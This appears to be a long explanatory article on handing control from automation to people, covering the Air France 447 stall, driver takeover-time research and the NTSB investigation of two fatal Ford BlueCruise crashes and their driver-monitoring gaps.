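The captain came back to an aircraft that was already deep in a stall, with its nose up, its engines near full power and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. He had more experience than the other two pilots and had played no part in the earlier errors, but he had missed the previous 97 seconds and needed to know what had happened in them to understand the situation.

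### What the crew could see and hear

When the autopilot disconnected, a red message and a warning light came on, and an alarm called the cavalry charge sounded. While the thrust remained locked, an amber message was displayed and a chime sounded every five seconds. Other messages followed on a screen with room for seven lines. The monitoring pilot read some of them aloud, in a manner the BEA calls disorganized, and mentioned the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, both of which resulted from the airspeed fault.

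Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed required the crew to recognize the fault themselves and then judge whether it affected the safety of the flight. If it did, they were to switch off the automatic systems and set a known thrust and pitch from memory. At cruising altitude, the pitch was 5 degrees nose-up. Air France had split the procedure into an emergency maneuver for dangerous cases and a checklist for the rest. A crew that judged the case not dangerous would skip the maneuver and use the checklist, which had no reminder to switch off the automatic systems.

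The monitoring pilot recognized the fault quickly, in 11 seconds, but neither copilot then called for the procedure for it.

The flight director displays two guidance bars on each pilot's main screen, and a pilot follows them by keeping them centered. The bars disappeared when the speed readings disagreed, but nobody had switched the flight director off, so they came back whenever two sources matched. For about ten seconds from 2:10:26, centering them required a climb of 6,000 feet per minute. From 2:10:47 until 2:11:40, a period covering most of the long stall warning, it required a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Air France instructed pilots to follow the bars or turn them off. The flying pilot may have been following them when he pulled back, though his stick movements alone cannot prove it.

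The speed display was also misleading after it recovered. An arrow beside the speed predicts its value ten seconds ahead. As the probe on the flying pilot's side thawed, the computer treated the jump in measured speed as acceleration, so the arrow could have shown the aircraft speeding up at about the time the stall warning began. The BEA notes that pilots regard flying too fast as a serious danger, and a pilot who thinks he is too fast has a reason to raise the nose. In December 2008 Airbus had told airlines that pilots could mistake the shaking of a low-speed stall for high-speed buffet, a vibration from flying too fast. It did not add that high-speed buffet does not occur on its fly-by-wire aircraft.

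The stall warning was also unreliable in these conditions. The angle that triggers it depends on the Mach number, so when ice made all three Mach readings too low, the threshold rose and the warning stopped. The BEA calculated that it should have sounded for several more seconds just after the disconnection. Later the aircraft was flying so slowly, and at such a steep angle, that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. By design, the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the flying pilot pushed the nose down soon after 2:12:17, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Because the warning stopped in the worst part of the stall and restarted when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, a crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. No instrument showed them the angle of attack directly.

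### Startle and rehearsal

According to the BEA, how pilots respond to an anomaly depends on how often they have met it. A very familiar signal can trigger an automatic response. A less familiar one may call for a known rule, but the pilots first have to recognize that the rule applies. If the event does not fit their picture of the situation at all, they have to rebuild that picture, which takes time and mental effort.

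Both copilots had practiced handling unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator the previous winter. Air France's exercise took place at low altitude and made the three airspeed readings drift together, so no alarm sounded and the pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust. Over the Atlantic, the same underlying fault occurred at night at 35,000 feet, setting off a burst of alarms and disconnecting the autopilot. The BEA found that the copilots had no high-altitude training in either the unreliable-airspeed procedure or manual flying.

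Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise caused little or no surprise because they expected it. Airbus and Air France managers acknowledged that startle is hard to create in a simulator because trainees soon learn the scenarios. Airbus had warned airlines in 2008 that crews needed to contain the "startle factor" and make measured inputs. The flying pilot's stop-to-stop roll inputs look like the reaction Airbus warned against, although flight recorder data cannot confirm that he was startled.

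Startle is a less convincing explanation for why neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA cites research in which people under a heavy workload fail to register alarms and favor what they see over what they hear. The crew may equally have heard the warning and not believed it. In similar incidents, crews noticed the stall warning, and many thought it was inconsistent with the situation.

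Stall training also had a gap. Pilots practiced responding to the first signs of a stall at low altitude, in simulators that did not reproduce a fully developed one. An Airbus training manual described training to recover from unusual attitudes as superfluous because the aircraft had protections. That reasoning holds only while normal law is active. The gap is close to the pattern Bainbridge described, in which automation takes away practice that people will need when it fails.

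### What earlier crews did

The BEA's human factors group asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded the same way. Its best evidence came from 13 earlier incidents in which A330s and A340s from five airlines lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise.

| Question | Result in the 13 incidents |
|---|---|
| Did the autopilot disconnect without action by the crew? | In all 13 |
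| Did the stall warning sound? | In 9 |
| Did the crew fail to identify unreliable airspeed? | In 4 |
| Did the data or the crews' accounts show use of the procedure or its memory items? | In none |
| Did the aircraft stay inside its flight envelope? | In all 13 |
| Did the crew get the autopilot and autothrust back? | In all 13 |

The pilots mostly held a cruise attitude or descended. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Their conditions were not obviously easier than those on Air France 447. In one incident the speed readings stayed wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on that flight, and some crews met strong turbulence.

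This record is strong evidence against the claim that most crews would have lost control after the handover, but it can't show that failure was rare. If each such event had the same independent chance $p$ of ending in a loss of control, the probability of 13 good outcomes in a row would be $(1-p)^{13}$, which is still 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.21. The sample was also not random, because the BEA studied only incidents with enough data. An airliner needs a failure rate far below one in five for a fault that its manufacturer had seen 16 times in about four years.

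The BEA excluded another incident from the 13 because it had no crew report. In 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, and both pilots pulled back abruptly on their sticks after the autopilot disengaged. The nose reached 13 degrees up and the stall warning sounded several times. The pilots responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its initial altitude. The crew of Air France 447 also pulled back abruptly, but unlike the TAM pilots, they kept pulling through a long stall warning.

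The evidence suggests that many other crews would probably have been confused and few would have used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but most would have kept the aircraft flying, largely because they would have disturbed its flight path less than the Air France 447 crew did.

That answer casts doubt on Airbus's safety case. Airbus had classified a sudden drop in several airspeeds as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, because it assumed that airlines trained crews in the procedure. The aircraft's safety after such a fault therefore depended partly on crews applying that procedure. There was no sign that any crew had done so in the 13 incidents, and the good outcomes concealed this. Airbus reviewed its own 16 incidents, concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed, and kept the classification.

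### Recommendations and the 2026 verdict

The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations to French, European, US, Brazilian, Senegalese and international bodies. They covered pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit ergonomics, certification, the relief of the captain, incident reporting, flight recorders, and search and rescue. Air France changed its equipment and crew training after the accident, and EASA took certification measures. Probes that tolerate more ice make this handover less frequent. Training and clearer displays matter when it still happens, and the 13 incidents suggest that both were needed.

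Accident investigators do not assign blame, so that question was left to the French courts. On May 21, 2026, almost 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that a lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found mistakes but no proof that these had caused the crash. The presiding judge on appeal, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain "within which the pilots' actions occurred".

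The appeal court went further than the jury in the Benavides case, which held Tesla only partly responsible. The word "solely" is also hard to reconcile with the earlier incidents, in which other crews faced similar faults and kept control. The court's view of the causal chain is better supported, since both companies were dealing with a known fault and relying on a response that crews seldom gave. Air France and Airbus have consistently denied criminal liability. According to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*, Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court.

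## How long people need to take over

The handover on Air France 447 would count as a success if judged only by how quickly the pilot first acted. Research on drivers has the same problem, because experiments differ in which moment they treat as the end of the takeover.

A driver who is reading when a takeover request sounds has to look up, get hands and feet back to the controls, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Researchers can time how long the driver takes to look back at the road, first act on the controls, reach a correct decision and regain stable control. In urgent simulator tests, the eyes usually return to the road within about a second and the first action follows a second or two later. Steering can take more than half a minute to settle. The correct decision is the hardest to time, because a camera can record a glance at a mirror but not whether the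 driver understood what was in it. Researchers infer the decision from what the driver does next.

### Five seconds of notice or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 32 BMW employees in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway while the driver did a visual task on a screen. The experimenters told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked for help. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident that blocked the lane, and the car issued a takeover request with a tone and an icon. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would reach the accident, and the other half had 7. A comparison group drove the same route by hand.

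The team counted an input as deliberate only if the driver turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10 percent of the way. The table gives averages for the 28 drivers who used automation and the 13 who drove manually whose data the team used.

| Measure | 5 s of notice | 7 s of notice |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
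| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds of notice took about one second longer to act than drivers given 5 seconds, and still had about one second more for the maneuver. Their slower reactions therefore did not mean they performed worse. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, fewer than half of the drivers looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. Failing to look did no harm in the simulator because the middle lane was empty, but on a busy road some of them might have hit a car in their blind spot.

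The experiment gives stronger evidence that automation made the maneuver rougher than that the extra two seconds made it smoother. Drivers taking over from automation reached two to three times the peak acceleration of manual drivers, a statistically significant difference at both notice periods. The 5-second and 7-second groups did not differ significantly. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, describe 7 seconds as a widely cited time budget that numerous later experiments adopted, even though Gold and colleagues had found that drivers given that much notice still performed worse than manual drivers.

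### Time to stable steering

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied a later stage of the handover. In their simulator, the automation switched off either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. According to Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, drivers at 70 mph needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their lateral control in either case, enough time to travel more than a kilometer.

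This is more than ten times the reaction times in the BMW experiment, but the results are compatible because the two teams timed different things. A driver can brake after two seconds and still be making uneven steering corrections half a minute later. The longer figure does not mean that every driver needs 40 seconds of notice. A driver whose steering has not settled may still stay in the lane on a straight, empty road, though the same unsteadiness would matter more beside a truck or on a tight curve.

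Loose wording also makes takeover times hard to compare. In a conference paper on takeover requests, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers take around 15 seconds to "regain control" and up to 40 seconds to stabilize it completely. The 15 seconds evidently covers more than a first touch of the brake, so it measures a different event from the 2 or 3 seconds reported in other experiments.

### What lengthens the first response

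A handover at the end of a freeway is less urgent than one at a crash scene. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers without time pressure. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until it asked them to resume control. Those who were reading took longer to respond, and their response times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the full range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and reports the researchers' advice to design for the range as well as the average.

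A driver who took 25.7 seconds when nothing was at stake might have taken over much faster with an obstacle ahead. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. It combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, using 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more, because each figure is an average over a group.

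Comparing conditions within the same experiment gives the best evidence of what causes the differences. Zhang and colleagues found these average effects:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s | No |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s | Yes |
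| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s | Yes |
| A hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | No |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Yes |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | No |
| A request with sound, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s | Yes |

A handheld device probably adds so much time because the driver has to put it down or move it out of the way. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request. They suggest that a mounted screen may be safer than a handheld phone, and that drivers should not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent.

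Some causes of a bad takeover barely affect takeover time. Across the 129 experiments, mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on how soon drivers acted. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, however, drivers with a harder memory task came closer to a collision after the request. Heavier traffic made drivers brake harder and steer more sharply, although everyone had the same notice. Fatigue may have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and others in which tired drivers with 5 seconds of notice braked harder than alert ones, chose worse paths and ran a higher risk of crashing.

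### The slow drivers decide the risk

A carmaker has to choose a time budget before it knows who will be driving. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. UN Regulation 157, in a clause that Eriksson quotes in a talk, also requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to respond before it starts stopping itself. Ten seconds is well above an average of 3 or even 5 seconds, but the crash risk depends on the drivers who take much longer than average.

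Takeover times are skewed, with many fast responses and a long tail of slow ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If $m$ is the median takeover time, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its logarithm and $b$ is the time budget, the share of drivers who have not acted in time is

$$P(T > b) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(b/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

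where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point.

This example uses $m = 5$ seconds and $\sigma = 0.5$. The median, $m$, is a guess, somewhat above the 3.95-second average that Zhang and colleagues report for low-urgency conditions. The value of $\sigma$ has more support. In the 14 experiments that reported both mean and median takeover times, the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution, that ratio equals $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.48.

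With a 10-second budget, $\ln(10/5)/0.5$ is about 1.39, and about 8 percent of drivers have not touched the controls when time runs out. At 130 km/h, the car has covered 361 meters by then. The last column of the table adds the assumption that one driver in 100 is asleep or otherwise never responds.

| Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers who have not acted | Same, if 1% never respond |
|---|---|---|---|
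| 5 s | 181 m | 50% | 50.5% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 25% | 26% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 8% | 9% |
| 15 s | 542 m | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| 20 s | 722 m | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Longer notice helps a great deal at first, but it can never bring the last column below 1 percent. Designers can learn little about that limit from the usual experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reported averages left out some participants who never responded. They also warn that accidents may result from extremely rare response times, such as a sleeping driver's, and that their analysis therefore cannot establish a safe time budget.

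Comparing only mean takeover times can even lead a carmaker to choose the worse warning. Suppose a different warning raises the median to 6 seconds but makes drivers more consistent, with $\sigma = 0.25$. The mean takeover time rises from 5.7 to 6.2 seconds, but the share of drivers who miss a 10-second deadline falls from 8 to 2 percent.

These figures are also too favorable to the driver, because they count drivers as in time if they take a first action before the time runs out, and avoiding an obstacle takes longer than that. The BMW drivers with 5 seconds of notice had roughly 3 seconds left after they first braked. If the maneuver takes 3 seconds, a driver with a 10-second budget has to act within 7 seconds, and a quarter of the drivers in the example would be too late.

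### Fitting the notice to the driver

Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will take in this situation and adds time for the maneuver, called the takeover buffer. Their 57 participants drove a simulator at 100 km/h, and each took control nine times to get past a collision ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task but always gave 7 seconds of notice. Nobody crashed, and ratings and driving were best when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after their first action, though most drivers still wanted more time than they got.

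The researchers derived a rule from these preferences. If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds, and otherwise it adds 5.30 seconds. The rule's average error in matching the budgets drivers said they wanted was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget.

That is a modest improvement on a measure of preference, and it does not show that the rule makes takeovers safer. Every driver had exactly 7 seconds, so a driver with a 5-second buffer had acted within 2 seconds. The good results may therefore be due more to quick drivers or easy situations than to the buffer. An experiment would have to vary the notice to separate these explanations, and none of these participants drove with an adaptive time budget.

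The rule can also give less time to a driver who is predicted to be slower. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, but one predicted to take 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smooth formula would easily fix this. Predicting the longest takeover times is harder, because a model that is accurate for most drivers can still badly underestimate how long the slowest few need.

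Liang and colleagues intend the method for situations that are not time-critical. Even the 9.35-second budget requires the car to recognize the edge of its operating envelope about 260 meters ahead at 100 km/h. The method would not have helped in those Tesla crashes where the software alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

### From the simulator to an ordinary drive

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. Simulators let researchers create emergencies safely, but participants know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen. Most of the experiments also tested the same people in more than one condition, which gave them practice. Liang's participants had a ten-minute practice drive, and each of the nine requests to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took control.

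The one-second difference between first and second takeovers suggests that an owner whose car has not issued a request for months would be slower than a typical participant. The real gap may well be larger, since even the first takeover in an experiment usually follows instructions and a demonstration. The BMW participants, for example, had learned on a practice drive what the request looked and sounded like, whereas an owner may first have to work out what the sound means.

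Another difference could have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues note that a simulated obstacle poses no danger, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a real road. They think simulators show the direction of an effect more reliably than the exact number of seconds. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a handheld phone also slows takeovers on the road, but much less safe to conclude that 10 seconds would be enough for 92 percent of owners.

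The available road data do not fill this gap. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Such reports normally come from trained test drivers, who watch the road and expect to intervene. In a separate comparison, people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot had much the same distribution of takeover times as simulator drivers, but both groups were monitoring the car. Neither result is much evidence of how quickly someone who has been reading for an hour could take over.

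Carmakers could measure takeover times directly. A Level 3 car can record when it issued each takeover request, how long the driver had gone without one, and when the driver acted. The published data would have to include unanswered requests to be useful for setting a time budget.

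## Whether the person is paying attention when control arrives

A driver using a Level 2 feature may never get a takeover request, so they must already be watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford cars using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free Level 2 feature, hit stopped vehicles and killed three people. Both cars had a camera that monitored the driver's face for inattention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) shows that the camera's software classified the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before each crash.

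### Why people stop watching

Norman Mackworth, whose work is the basis for Bainbridge's half-hour limit, published his best-known vigilance experiment in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half-hour, and participants had to press a key each time. They missed about 16 percent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second, with little change after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do and expected a signal every few minutes, whereas a driver may go months between hazards that the car cannot handle.

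Automation complacency is a different problem, in which people check a machine too little because it has worked steadily. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. The first group caught about a third of the faults the system missed, and the second about four-fifths. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of them. Evidently they could monitor the gauges, but when they had other tasks, they shifted their attention to those that seemed to need it more.

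The rarity of failures also affects whether people notice them. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers needed less than half a second of footage to spot most of them (Wolfe and others, 2019). When only 1 percent did, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time (Kosovicheva and others, 2022).

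This is how a more reliable system can have a less ready supervisor. If the system fails $f$ times in 10,000 hours and the supervisor misses a share $m$ of the failures, the number that nobody catches is

$$U = f \times m$$

Suppose a system fails 10 times in 10,000 hours and its supervisor misses 5 percent of the failures, so $U$, the expected number of missed failures, is 0.5. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but the supervisor then misses 57 percent of failures, as the viewers did, $U$ is 0.57 and the improvement has made nobody safer. These numbers are only an illustration, since watching clips is not driving. Because the miss rate $m$ cannot exceed 1, a large enough improvement in reliability always lowers $U$, but a smaller one can raise it if the supervisor becomes less attentive.

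Studies of drivers on ordinary roads have had similar results. According to research by Reagan and others (2025), cited by the NTSB, drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving with later Level 2 systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with earlier ones from the same manufacturer. In a 2024 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, owners of three makes of car said they were more likely to do other things while their system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving by hand.

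Even someone whose job is to supervise the automation may not be watching when they need to take over. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction but also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed its recordings of operators' behavior.

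### How a car checks its driver

The older way to monitor attention, which Autopilot used, is to measure torque on the steering wheel. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque, sooner than Autopilot's did at moderate speeds. On the trip that ended in the Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. Drivers also get used to the warnings as a routine part of the trip. In a study by Mueller and others (2025), drivers using a torque-based system received an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

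A camera gives more direct evidence. The NTSB describes how the one in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E works:

1. The camera, on top of the steering column, films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing.
2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the infotainment screen, the instrument cluster, a side window or the windshield. Only the windshield counts as attentive.
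3. A timer runs while the gaze is off the road. Normally it resets as soon as the software detects a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds.
4. After 5 seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
5. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts grow more urgent and include one the driver can feel. The car finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

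Some manufacturers add a lockout for drivers who keep ignoring alerts, like the Autosteer suspension in Tesla's 2023 recall.

| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Gaze zone | The direction of the eyes | A phone in the line of sight, or a wandering mind |
| Off-road timer | The length of one look away | A long series of shorter looks |
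| Response to alerts | Whether the driver looks up when prompted | Whether the driver then notices the hazard |

The timer leaves a particularly large gap, because a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and back at the road for 0.2 seconds would never hear a chime, despite having their eyes off the road 96 percent of the time.

Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature infers drowsiness from variation in the driver's steering, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering.

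### San Antonio: glances too short to see a stopped car

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E was traveling in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 70 mph. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the same lane. The NTSB could not determine why it had stopped, but its driver was heavily intoxicated. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver ahead of the Ford had seen the Honda in time to change lanes.

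The Ford driver was following directions on the infotainment screen to a charging station. This table combines the car's alert records with its gaze data for the last five seconds.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 s | The car alerts the driver after he has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| About 12 s | The Honda comes into clear view, 1,300 feet ahead |
| 8 s | The car alerts him again, after another look away of at least 5 seconds |
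| 5.0 to 3.6 s | He looks at the infotainment screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | He looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | He looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 s | He looks at the road |
| 0 s | The Ford hits the Honda at 74.7 mph |

Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and the crash killed the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had minor injuries and later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

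In those five seconds he looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances. None was long enough for him to recognize that the vehicle ahead was stationary, but each one reset the timer. The software recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was within the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices, so none would have broken a rule applied to each glance separately.

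The second alert came when the Honda was already in plain view, nearly 900 feet away. This gave the driver 8 seconds' notice, more than the 7 seconds in many takeover experiments. But unlike a takeover request, this alert only directed him to look up, and once he had, nothing prompted him to keep looking.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E was traveling in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down ahead of it, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind the Prius to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the drivers of the Prius and the Elantra, who were outside their cars or getting out. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or steered before impact.

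The gaze data were very different from San Antonio's. Throughout the last five seconds, the software placed the driver's gaze on the windshield and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before impact showed her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark, rectangular object that resembled a phone.

NTSB investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E. They had a man sit in the same position, hold a phone where she had held the object, and look at it. The software recorded him as looking at the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without the phone, it correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it could not see what was between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

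The test proves that a driver could use a phone this way without triggering an alert, but not that she was reading one. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators had no access to the phone to check for other use.

She was also drunk, with a blood alcohol level that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood test also found cannabis. Alcohol could explain a failure to respond even if she was looking at the road. The NTSB named impairment and distraction together as the probable cause, and the evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

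Her speed reduced the time she had to react. The sight line to the Elantra was at least 524 feet, which takes 5 seconds to cover at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin an evasive maneuver.

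### Why the cars did not brake

In both crashes, the automation left its operating envelope without warning the driver. Ford set one of the limits deliberately. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. This is meant to avoid false alarms, because signs and overpasses can register as stopped vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention the limit.

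Automatic emergency braking had no such cutoff, but it required the highest level of confidence from the combined radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the car first recorded the Elantra as a stationary vehicle, at the lowest confidence level, 0.4 seconds before impact. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect braking systems of that generation to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed.

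In these conditions the driver was the only safeguard, and the camera was there to keep the driver attentive. BlueCruise avoided one fault that the NTSB had found in Autopilot, because its hands-free mode works only on approved, limited-access highways, but both crashes happened on such roads.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles, and that NHTSA require similar changes in all new passenger vehicles capable of Level 2. It said the systems should warn about short glances that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in the line of sight, and issue alerts at intervals that keep the driver's eyes on the road. The NTSB also asked Ford to make BlueCruise unavailable when emergency braking is off, and to limit speeding while BlueCruise is in use. It repeated an earlier request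 that NHTSA require all new vehicles to have systems that detect alcohol impairment and can prevent or limit driving. In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked for responses within 90 days.

According to ArcaMax, Ford's spokesperson said that the company would seriously consider the recommendations and that the investigation had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That finding is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns equipment that worked as Ford designed it. She also called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents". This is misleading about San Antonio, where police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, though the driver of the car he hit was drunk. Shepardson reports a narrower version of Ford's point, that the Mach-E driver was impaired in one of the two crashes.

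Ford had early evidence that drivers might not stay ready to take control. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, when Ford was developing BlueCruise. The documents show that some test drivers stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to warnings to retake control. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that in one early trial using Super Cruise, a rival system from General Motors, 80 percent of participants missed critical warning cues when the system disengaged. Ford says it improved its displays and messages before the launch.

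Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and pointed to more than half a billion miles of use. Tesla had made a similar claim about Autopilot, but the drivers in these crashes, as in the Autopilot crashes, were not paying attention. The mileage is also weak evidence of safety without a complete count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

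### Whether stricter monitoring would work

Alerts bring drivers' eyes back to the road. In the Philadelphia crash, the car recorded the driver looking at the road 3 seconds after an alert and 23 seconds before impact. It is harder to determine how long the effect lasts and whether drivers take in what they see.

Stricter rules already exist. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, reserves its top ratings for cars whose monitoring meets requirements that Ford's system did not:

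| Behavior | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Forward gaze needed to reset the clock | Usually 0.2 s | 2 s for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

In San Antonio, a 3-second limit would have brought the second alert forward by at least 2 seconds. It is less clear whether the rule on repeated glances would have helped. The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over the limit. But the alert 29 seconds before the crash followed at least 5 seconds of looking away, so most of that first look came before the 30-second period began. If he watched the road for 2 seconds after the second alert, the clock would have restarted, and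 the 4 seconds of screen glances before the crash would not have triggered the rule. The published data do not show where he was looking between the second alert and the last five seconds.

Drivers could still stay within the stricter limits while paying little attention. Someone who alternated 2.9 seconds looking away with 2 seconds looking at the road would spend 59 percent of the time looking away without getting an alert. That is much better than 96 percent, and each 2-second look at the road gives the driver a fair chance to notice a stopped car. The length of each glance away also matters. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, hazards appeared just as drivers looked back at the road. After glances away of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond, and collisions were more frequent. After glances away of less than 1.1 seconds,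 they took 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions.

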